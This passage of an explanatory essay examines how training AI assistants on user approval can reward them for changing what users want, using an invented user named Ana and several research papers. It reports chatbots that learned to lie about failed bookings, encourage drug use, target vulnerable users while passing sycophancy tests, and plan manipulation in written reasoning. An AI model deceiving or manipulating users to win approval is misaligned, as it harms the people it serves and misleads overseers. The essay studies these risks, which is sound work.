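The researchers had a language model sort about 68,000 messages from two public collections into these eight roles or none. In the larger collection, WildChat, which covers 2023 and early 2024, 18% of messages fitted one of the roles. This is a share of the messages left after the researchers filtered out those with nothing personal in them, not of everything people asked. In ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026, the figure was 38%.

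In both collections, over 90% of the messages about understanding people or judging conduct asked for an answer rather than for help in reaching one. When people were choosing what to do, only about 45% asked the assistant to choose. So people seem readier to ask an assistant what a situation means than to let it decide what they should do. Keeping the decision to themselves protects them little if it depends mostly on what they take their wish to mean, as in Ana's case.

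Public collections may not reflect what people ask in private, so Cheng and colleagues also had 52 people donate their own histories, which contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. A program labelled the messages, and the researchers received only the labels. The share of personal questions in which people treated the assistant as an oracle rose steadily over the period.

The rise is less certain when all messages are counted. Oracle requests then went from 7.3% to 13.0%, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The first three months contain only 82 messages from three people, so the 7.3% represents about six messages. The later months include all 52 participants, so some of the change could come from new people joining rather than from anyone changing their habits. The researchers had also selected people who regularly used an assistant for personal matters,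 so 13% is probably higher than the figure for users in general.

### What makes people ask for answers

The assistant's behaviour seems to have some effect on how often people make oracle requests. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people used an assistant that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference is only about one message in a hundred, but participants were assigned at random, so the assistants probably caused it.

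People came to use the two biased assistants differently. Over the three weeks, they increasingly asked the agreeable one to interpret them and their relationships, and the challenging one to judge right and wrong. Making an assistant more willing to disagree might therefore not be enough alone to stop people from treating it as an authority.

In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to take a job. All of them talked to an AI, but some believed it was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages from people who knew it was an AI and 11.1% of messages from those who thought it was human. The AI may have written in a way that invited fewer such requests when it posed as a human. In their opening messages, before the AI had replied, the two groups asked for answers about equally often. People changed their minds by about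 the same amount in both groups, but those who made at least one oracle request changed theirs more than those who made none. Asking for a verdict may have made them easier to influence, or they may have asked because they were already more open to influence.

### Do people choose to defer?

A fair reply is that none of this is new. People consulted the oracle at Delphi, medieval rulers had astrologers, and almost everyone has asked a friend what to do. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone isn't disempowerment. Adults sometimes willingly accept another person's authority, and Ana could decide that she would rather have an assistant settle the matter than spend another year on it.

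Asking for a verdict can also help people think. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. Similarly, Ana might read that her wish to paint is only burnout, feel annoyed, and realise how much she wants to do it. Her message would still count as an oracle request, because the typology covers how people ask, not what they do with the answer. But unlike a coin, an assistant usually explains its verdict using everything she has told it, which leaves her less room to notice her own reaction.

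People also seem to keep control in most of their conversations with assistants. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 250,000 Claude conversations and judged that the user led in 72% of them. Users reworked what Claude produced far more often than they used it unchanged. But these conversations were mostly about work, where people can usually tell whether a document does what they wanted. Ana could direct every sentence of her resignation letter and still have accepted the assistant's account of why she wants to resign.

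People who defer by choice should at least know they are doing it, but many of the 52 people who donated their histories didn't. When they ranked the ways they used AI before seeing the results, only 12 correctly named their most common one. As a group, they ranked gathering information to make their own judgement second, when it was second to last, and having the AI decide for them fourth, when it was first. After seeing the results, 19 said they meant to rely on AI less in this way, and one wrote, "I doubt myself a LOT".

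Some of that regret may have come from the program's labels for the two kinds of request, "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Few people would be proud of a high score on the first. Fewer than half of the participants (23) said they used AI more than they would like overall, while 25 said they used it about the right amount. When asked how an AI should answer personal questions, six leaned towards being told what to do, 22 towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance.

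People's preferences also depend on what they are trying to do. In the study, 198 people compared pairs of replies, one from an ordinary model and one from a version trained to leave more of the judgement to the user. People asked to pick the reply they preferred chose the second model's reply 46% of the time. People asked to pick the reply that would help them reason for themselves chose it 53% of the time. The gap is small, but it suggests that someone who gives a verdict a thumbs up may not have wanted to hand over the judgement.

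The appeal to choice therefore works only for some users, and a record of what they typed can't show which ones. It is also easier to choose a human adviser knowingly than an assistant. Ana knows roughly what her sister thinks about money, art and family, so she can discount her sister's advice accordingly. She knows much less about what an assistant favours, and a friend who has consulted the same assistant can't give her an independent second opinion.

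## Why might training reward an assistant for changing what users want?

A developer who rewards an assistant for highly rated replies may only intend it to give people what they already want. But ratings also rise if people come to want something easier to provide, and training based only on ratings rewards the assistant in both cases. An assistant could therefore learn to change what its users endorse even though nobody designed it to.

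### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting over time. For a cleaning robot, the states are the possible conditions of the room, and the actions are the robot's movements. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function scores each step. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

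The reward function never changes, which suits a cleaning robot better than a person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore put the person into the model. Their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has these parts:

- states, s, which describe the outside world
- actions, a, which the AI system can take
- cognitive states, θ, each covering everything about the person that affects how they evaluate an action, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences
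- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next combination of s and θ, given the current combination and the action
- a reward function for each cognitive state, R_θ, which scores every step as a person in that state would

In this model, an action can change the person as well as the world. The same step can also score differently depending on which of the person's cognitive states is used to evaluate it. Someone therefore has to decide which scores count, unless one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and the mathematics can't identify the best policy until someone chooses which version of the person to serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this model, likewise concludes that the aim of alignment remains undefined without that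 choice.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his usual self. The usual Bob scores any step on which the system shows him conspiracy theories at −100, even if he would already believe them by then, while the converted Bob scores it at +100. When the system does nothing, the usual Bob scores the step at 10 and the converted Bob scores it at −100.

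The table gives the totals over ten steps.

| Policy | Scored throughout by the usual Bob | Scored throughout by the converted Bob | Each step scored by Bob as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracy theories | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |
| Never show them | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |

The usual Bob and the converted Bob disagree about which policy is better, so the case is normatively ambiguous. The last column uses what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. It may seem the fairest way to score, since it scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time work roughly this way, because each click reflects what the user wants when clicking.

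Under real-time reward, the first act of influence scores −100, because Bob hasn't changed yet. Each of the remaining H − 1 acts scores +100, so the total is 100(H − 2). Doing nothing for H steps scores 10H, which is better when there are only two steps, by 20 to 0. With three steps, influence scores higher, by 100 to 30, and each further step adds 90 to its lead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the changed person's long-run average score would be higher than the unchanged person's could ever be, real-time reward favours changing them once the horizon is long enough.

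Adding up Bob's scores can't settle whether converting him is right. A defender of real-time reward could say that if the numbers are right, conversion is best because Bob ends up much more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up the scores assumes that the two versions of Bob use the same scale, which philosophers dispute. The usual Bob could also object more strongly if he knew there would be ten steps, by scoring the first one −1,000 so that conversion would lower the total. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would ever have reason to stop.

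The same numbers can also apply to influence many people would welcome. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at first but favours it once she has some energy. The states, scores and transitions match Bob's exactly, so a system given only those would have to treat the two cases alike.

### Ana's endorsement as part of θ

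Carroll and colleagues don't apply their model specifically to endorsement, but it is easy to extend to it. Let θ be the desire Ana endorses, and suppose she rates each conversation with her assistant from 0 to 10. The ratings here are invented.

| First reply | First rating | Each later rating | Total for 1 conversation | Total for 3 | Total for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no side | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
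| "Painting is who you are" | 9 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 45 |
| "This is burnout" | 2 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 74 |

If the assistant takes no side, Ana stays undecided and is mildly satisfied each time. If it tells her painting is who she is, she is delighted. But then she needs help selling her work and living on less money, which is difficult to provide, and her ratings fall. If it tells her she is burnt out, she is annoyed at first. Once she accepts this, she mostly wants reassurance and advice about rest, which any assistant can provide.

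Training favours the painting reply if it counts only the first rating, and the burnout reply if it adds up the ratings from three or more conversations. Two developers with equally good intentions could therefore push Ana in opposite directions just because they counted different numbers of conversations. In both cases, the favoured reply depends on how easily each version of Ana is pleased, and neither developer would have considered which desire she would have endorsed without the assistant.

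### Serving the person as they were

A developer could try to avoid this by learning what someone wants at the start and scoring everything by that standard, which Carroll and colleagues call initial reward. If Bob is his usual self at the start, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. If he returned to his usual self, the system would convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later might not help, because once locked in, he would say that he likes things as they are.

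Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot. Its developer learns what a user named Charlie prefers while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then trains the chatbot to score well by those preferences over long simulated conversations. The chatbot would probably keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Something similar could happen to Ana if a developer recorded her preferences in the week after her trial, when she was sure that her wish to paint was only a symptom.

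Initial reward can also lead a system to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score every step −10. Ana might similarly love painting on Sundays but dislike it as a job.

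### Hidden incentives in recommender systems

Some of this analysis began with recommender systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news service that scores its software on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The software could raise its score by making better predictions, but also by changing users' interests or driving away the people whose clicks are hard to predict.

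Whether an assistant learns to change what users want depends on the training method. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. In one of their tests, a program had to predict random numbers. The best guess for the current number was always zero, but a worse guess made later numbers less variable and so easier to predict. Programs with ordinary training didn't learn to make the worse guess.

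The researchers then added an outer loop to the training. They trained several copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The scoring rule hadn't changed, but many programs now learned to make bad guesses, because the outer loop favoured copies that had made their own future easier. In a simulated news service, the same procedure made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations changed users, it doesn't show how easily real readers change. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether commercial recommenders have learned harmful long-term strategies.

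Krueger and colleagues also anticipate the problem of lock-in. They distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. The first is often better, since good arguments and evidence also change people's minds.

### Training chatbots on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what chatbots learn when they are rewarded for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. The same model also simulated the users and their ratings, though GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings in one setting. These ratings stood in for a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what the simulated users liked, collected new conversations with the updated version,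 and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

They used four settings, and the chatbot learned something harmful in each:

- **Therapy:** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded support for it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** A booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
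- **Advice:** Users were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Politics:** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

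Safety measures helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. With this filtering, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped lying but learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

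The advice setting comes closest to Ana's situation, because users were unsure what to do and the chatbot affected their decision. It is also the least realistic, since the researchers arranged for users who took the harmful action to have a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. In the therapy setting, users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the chatbot only had to agree with them. Simulated users also have no settled values for a conversation to change. These experiments are good evidence that training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit weaknesses in people's approval, but they don't show that training can lastingly change what people endorse.

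Later work has found similar trade-offs with other simulated audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that win people over. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

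*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Users of Meta's assistant can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts, then used its predictions as part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested two versions on the public, and the one with more weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than a version without this reward. Its tone was more positive and "bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores were lower. Too much weight on hearts could lead the chatbot to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

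The Meta study shows that real users' approval can change how a chatbot behaves. A more cheerful tone could explain all the extra hearts, so the study doesn't show that the users changed.

A better-known case is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People who tried the model before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong. If Ana had told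 that model late one night that she was going to resign in the morning, it might well have encouraged her.

### Incentives, tendencies and intentions

An influence incentive is a property of a training objective and doesn't imply that the assistant wants to change people. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates one if every policy that maximises it would make the person's cognitive state develop differently than if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, simple arithmetic is enough to show this, without training a system. Their definition is deliberately broad and includes side effects. If a developer rewarded a system only for acting randomly, and random actions happened to change people, the objective would still create an influence incentive.

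A learned tendency is what a particular assistant does after training. An assistant may never act on an incentive, because training didn't produce the strategy or other rewards outweighed it. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested, for example, didn't favour the verdicts that users seemed to like. Researchers have to observe how an assistant behaves to find out whether it has a tendency.

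For an assistant to intend to change a user, it would have to choose a reply because the reply would change them. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this by having their trained chatbots write out their reasoning before answering. With vulnerable users, the reasoning often contained plans to manipulate them, usually with the justification that this was for their own good. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at an answer, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent.

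Ana has more reason to care about the assistant's tendency than about whether it has a plan for her. Suppose it attributes wishes like hers to burnout because people who accepted that explanation gave good ratings during training. This would influence her just as much with or without a plan.

### Do short conversations remove the incentive?

Developers often score one reply or a short conversation at a time. Changing someone can take a while and lower their approval at first, so an assistant has little incentive to do it if later conversations don't count. With a horizon of one or two steps, the system in Bob's case scores best by leaving him alone. The burnout reply also scores worse than the alternative if only Ana's first rating counts.

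The evidence for this objection is limited. Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, but they attributed this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective. Han and colleagues report that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model than heart reactions.

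The objection works best against slow influence that is rewarded only later, but it doesn't rule out influence that is rewarded immediately. People rate a reply after reading it, and by then it may have changed the standard they use to rate it. If Bob gave his rating just after his conversion, a single act of influence would score 100 and doing nothing would score 10. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, a single reply changed how strongly people felt they were in the right, and they rated the approving replies higher.

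A longer horizon would remove some of these incentives but add others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes users trust the service less. A system that accounts for later clicks has an incentive to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But the same system could benefit from slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive habits.

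The same may be true of OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But in the invented example, the burnout reply keeps Ana satisfied the longest.

If training scores each reply separately, an assistant gets no credit for how Ana feels next month, however much it remembers about her. But memory can help it predict which replies are likely to work on her, much as the character descriptions did for the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that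 assistants which learn about individual users could gradually move them towards preferences that are commercially or politically useful. The paper presents this as a risk, not an observed effect.

The incentive would be strongest if developers combined memory with long-horizon training, because an assistant could then influence someone over months and be rewarded for the results. Developers already reward models for completing long tasks such as writing software, but they can often test whether the software works. The obvious long-term measures for personal advice are satisfaction and continued use, and both depend on what the user has come to want.

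Developers could also lengthen the horizon by accident. Companies often test several versions of an assistant and release the one that users like best or use most, which resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in the second week. If one version happened to make people rely more on its verdicts, and those people came back more often, the company would tend to keep that version, even if it had trained the assistant on single replies. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

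## Can an objective be written that removes the incentive?

Since 2020, researchers have proposed several alternatives to training objectives that reward an assistant for changing what users want. Each prevents some kinds of influence but fails in some simple case, either because it allows other kinds or because it rules out help that people would welcome. Most also assume that the person already has preferences to protect, which is doubtful when someone asks an assistant which of her desires to trust.

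### Choosing whom to ask

Some systems have to work out what a person wants while also acting on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and accepts whatever answer comes back. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will score 10 if the goal turns out to be banking and 1 if it turns out to be medicine. If the child wants the highest score and knows that the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine, the child will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from asking, having known both answers already, and has in effect chosen the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

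The child would ask the mother even if it meant losing one point, because 9 is more than 1. But someone who cared only about banking, or only about medicine, would rather have kept the point.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it learns. They call a process uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine how likely each reward function is to be correct, so asking a question can only reveal those facts. The child's process would be uninfluenceable if both parents were sure to give the same answer and the child didn't know what it was.

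An uninfluenceable process is never riggable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both parents favour banking. If the child asks them, the probability goes to 100% half the time and to 0% the other half, which averages 50%. If the child doesn't ask, the probability stays at 50%. Asking makes the child better informed but doesn't make banking more likely on average.

The general proof has the same form. Let R be a reward function, μ the facts about the world, h what the agent has seen, and π its policy. In an uninfluenceable process, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over μ. Averaging this over everything the agent might see while following π gives Σ P(R | μ) P(μ). This sum doesn't depend on π, so no policy can make R more likely on average.

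The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent scores if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it scores if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing the rule, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

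Agents can also gain by not asking which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 if banking was the right goal, the stethoscope was worth 1 if medicine was, and each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward. When both parents would have said medicine, the agent took the money without asking either parent. Because it hadn't asked, its reward function gave each career half weight, so the money counted for 5. The agent scored −0.1 on the goal that both parents would have given it.

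The paper's remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The developer picks a default policy in advance, and the agent pursues whatever goal it would have learned by following that policy, regardless of what it actually does. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal someone would have written down and put in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could write its own note, but it wouldn't learn from that what the envelope would otherwise have contained. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted even if the agent went to the father.

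This stops the agent from choosing its adviser, but only because the developer has already chosen one. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Developers would therefore have to settle a great deal before the process starts.

### When there is no answer to find

Unlike the child's parents, Ana may not have an opinion yet. Suppose she would side with her job if the assistant mentioned burnout, and with painting if it mentioned how often the wish has come back. Both responses are facts about Ana, just as each parent's answer is a fact about the child's family, but no fact about her determines which consideration the assistant should mention. Her case therefore has the same structure as the one where the parents disagree. An assistant that takes its goal from her answer can choose the goal by choosing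 what to say before she answers.

The remedy then depends on the default. If the default is that Ana never opens the conversation, the assistant would learn that she is undecided and give each goal half weight, but it still wouldn't be neutral. If it could score 10 by serving a lawyer and 1 by serving a painter, half weights would make the firm worth 5 and painting worth 0.5, so it would favour the firm, as the agent in the grid went for the money.

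Another default, such as an hour of writing alone or a talk with her sister, might produce a definite answer. But those two might produce different answers, and the developer would have to pick one. What Ana came to think during the real conversation would count only as evidence of what she would have thought under the default. If the conversation helped her see something she would otherwise have missed, the assistant would have no reason to act on it.

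### Giving no credit for a changed user

Another approach lets the assistant affect Ana but gives it no credit for gains that come from having changed her. Everitt, Carey and colleagues show how to find such gains with causal influence diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (2021). In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and the agent's decisions and score each have their own kind of node. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it can change its score by changing that thing. This requires a chain of arrows from the agent's decision through the thing to the score.

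A diagram of Ana's conversations would have at least two such chains:

- reply → clarity and accuracy of the advice → ratings
- reply → which desire Ana endorses → ratings

A developer can't stop a reply from affecting Ana, but can score the reply as if it hadn't. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for what it calls delicate parts of the world, which are easy to harm deliberately and hard to specify a good outcome for. A person's political beliefs are one of its examples. The developer chooses a default action and estimates how the delicate part would have developed after it. Each possible action then gets the score it would have earned if the delicate part had developed that way.

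One test of the idea uses an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Under a path-specific objective, the agent's score assumes that the person is still on the path, so the short route is worth nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short route, so it still responds to the path being clear but has no incentive to clear it.

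For Ana's invented ratings in the previous section, suppose the default reply takes no side, and that after it she would stay undecided and rate each of the nine later conversations 5. A path-specific score would keep her rating of the actual first reply but count each later conversation as a 5.

| First reply | Ordinary total for 10 conversations | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no side | 50 | 50 |
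| "Painting is who you are" | 45 | 54 |
| "This is burnout" | 74 | 47 |

The assistant no longer gains from turning Ana into someone who is easier to please, so the burnout reply drops from best to worst. But the painting reply now comes first, because undecided people enjoy hearing it, and it changes what she endorses just as much as it did before. The score simply leaves the change out. (This assumes that her first rating didn't itself depend on the change. If it did, the developer would also have to estimate how she would have rated the reply while still undecided.)

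A path-specific objective therefore makes an assistant indifferent to its effect on Ana but does not protect her from that effect. In this example, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive over what she endorses, but it still has an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' broader sense, because the best-scoring reply changes her.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others influence them in many directions.

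The desires a person endorses may be less stable, at least briefly. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people gave more weight to ambition for a short time after using the chatbots, even though the chatbots were instructed to recommend nothing. Someone like Ana, who asks because she is unsure, may also be hearing from only one adviser.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests without making the recommendations much less accurate, but did not stop it. Simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often. The same could happen with real users. If the content a user finds most interesting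 also radicalises them, showing it only because it is interesting would radicalise them as much as if it had been chosen to change them.

The method is also hard to apply. Experiments alone can't measure the effects it needs over more than one step, because nobody can observe Ana living with the results of one reply while holding the view she would have formed after another. The developer has to simulate her or make further assumptions. The developer must also draw the right diagram, find a way to observe beliefs, and decide which parts of a person are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call that last decision a complicated ethical one.

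A path-specific objective has a more basic drawback for an assistant that people ask about their own desires. Ana asked for help forming a judgement, but the objective gives the assistant no credit for helping her form a good one, because that benefit also comes through a change in her state.

### Shorter horizons

Shortening the horizon removes the reward for slow influence but not for quick influence, and it can even create an incentive that a longer horizon lacked. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influencing someone costs 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving them alone earns 1 point per step. Influence gives the higher total for every horizon from 6 to 15 steps and the lower total for all others. A developer who found no incentive at five steps therefore could not assume there was none at six.

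It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Some video services have chosen recommendations one at a time, picking the one that a model predicts will lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a developer keeps retraining such a model on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the strategy that long-horizon training would have found. So if a developer scored each of an assistant's replies by how likely the user was to return next month, the assistant could learn month-long strategies even though it was trained to optimize one reply at a time.

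### Penalties for changing people

An objective could keep a long horizon but penalize changes to the user's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. For each item a user chooses, their objective adds together scores for how well it suits the user's current preferences, the preferences they started with, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed without the recommender. If the system changes someone's preferences a great deal, items that suit the new preferences will score badly on the other two measures.

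The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Fit with current preferences | Fit with starting preferences | Fit with natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system drew users with similar tastes towards a single set of preferences. Adding the penalty reduced the system's fit with users' current preferences by about 30%, but left their preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been. The short-horizon system moved users in the same direction as the unpenalised long-horizon system, though less far.

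These results show that a penalty can work when a developer can measure the right preferences. They don't show that the preferences measured here were the right ones, since the penalised system did well on the same scores that its training rewarded. The researchers also designed the simulation so that an unpenalised system would gain by manipulating people. In another test, the system had to learn from users' past choices how their preferences change, and the penalty still worked. But that method needs a correct account of how preferences lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of data on real people's behaviour is enough to establish one.

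The penalty depends on knowing how a user would otherwise have changed. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare each user with a version of that person who could see all the content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Since no such person exists, they use a user who receives random recommendations.

The equivalent for an assistant isn't clear. Random text would be useless to Ana. Without an assistant, she might write in a diary, ask her sister, search the internet, or work late and not think about it, and each of these could leave her with a different view. Her sister and colleagues might also have consulted assistants. A developer who chose one of these alternatives as the baseline would be choosing which influences on Ana count as normal.

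The natural course may not be a good one either. Suppose everyone at Ana's firm treats artistic ambitions as a symptom of stress, and she would have gone on believing this without the assistant. If the assistant helped her question that belief, a penalty would count the change as harm. Carroll and colleagues describe their baselines as a short list of changes that are probably safe, meant to help developers notice systems that need a closer look. That use is more defensible than training an assistant to avoid every change not on the list.

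### Eight objectives compared

In the later paper that introduced dynamic-reward processes, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences can change. The objectives differ mainly in which version of a person's preferences they use to score outcomes.

| Objective | Who scores the system's actions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
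| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays off even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in their early views, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and still pushes the reluctant poet into poetry |
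| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developer chooses | Depends on that choice, and can still move the person away from the chosen state |
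| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Ordinary training on human ratings is most like final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain sycophancy.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of a person opposes. In one example, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their usual state, but 25 and 20 in an altered state. Both versions would rather the system did nothing. But the person scores both options higher in the altered state, so the system earns more reward by putting them in that state and keeping them there.

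ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy, including one that changes the person, only if every version of the person would score it at least as highly as inaction. Carroll and colleagues call this condition unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other could raise one version's score without lowering another's.

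This protects Bob, because his usual self vetoes the conspiracy theories. But it also stops the AI trainer from nudging Diana off her couch, because her tired self vetoes the nudge. The two cases have identical numbers, so the objective can't prevent one and allow the other.

ParetoUD can be permissive when the versions agree. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The objective therefore lets the system persuade Taylor to take up either career, and it has no basis for choosing between them. Ana might be in the same position if her present self, the contented lawyer and the contented painter all agreed that another ten years of indecision would be worst. ParetoUD, though it is the most cautious objective on the list, would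 then let an assistant make an arbitrary choice for her.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. If the system can change the version of the person who does the scoring, it can raise its score by doing so, as with real-time and final reward. If the scorer is fixed, as with initial, natural-shifts and privileged reward, the system can still override the person who has to live with the result. And if the system must leave people's development alone or satisfy every version of them, it can seldom do anything that would matter to them.

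These examples of failure don't prove that no objective could succeed. Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. But their examples assume that the system knows exactly what every version of the user prefers, so better measurement alone wouldn't prevent the failures. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without settling which version of a friend they should serve.

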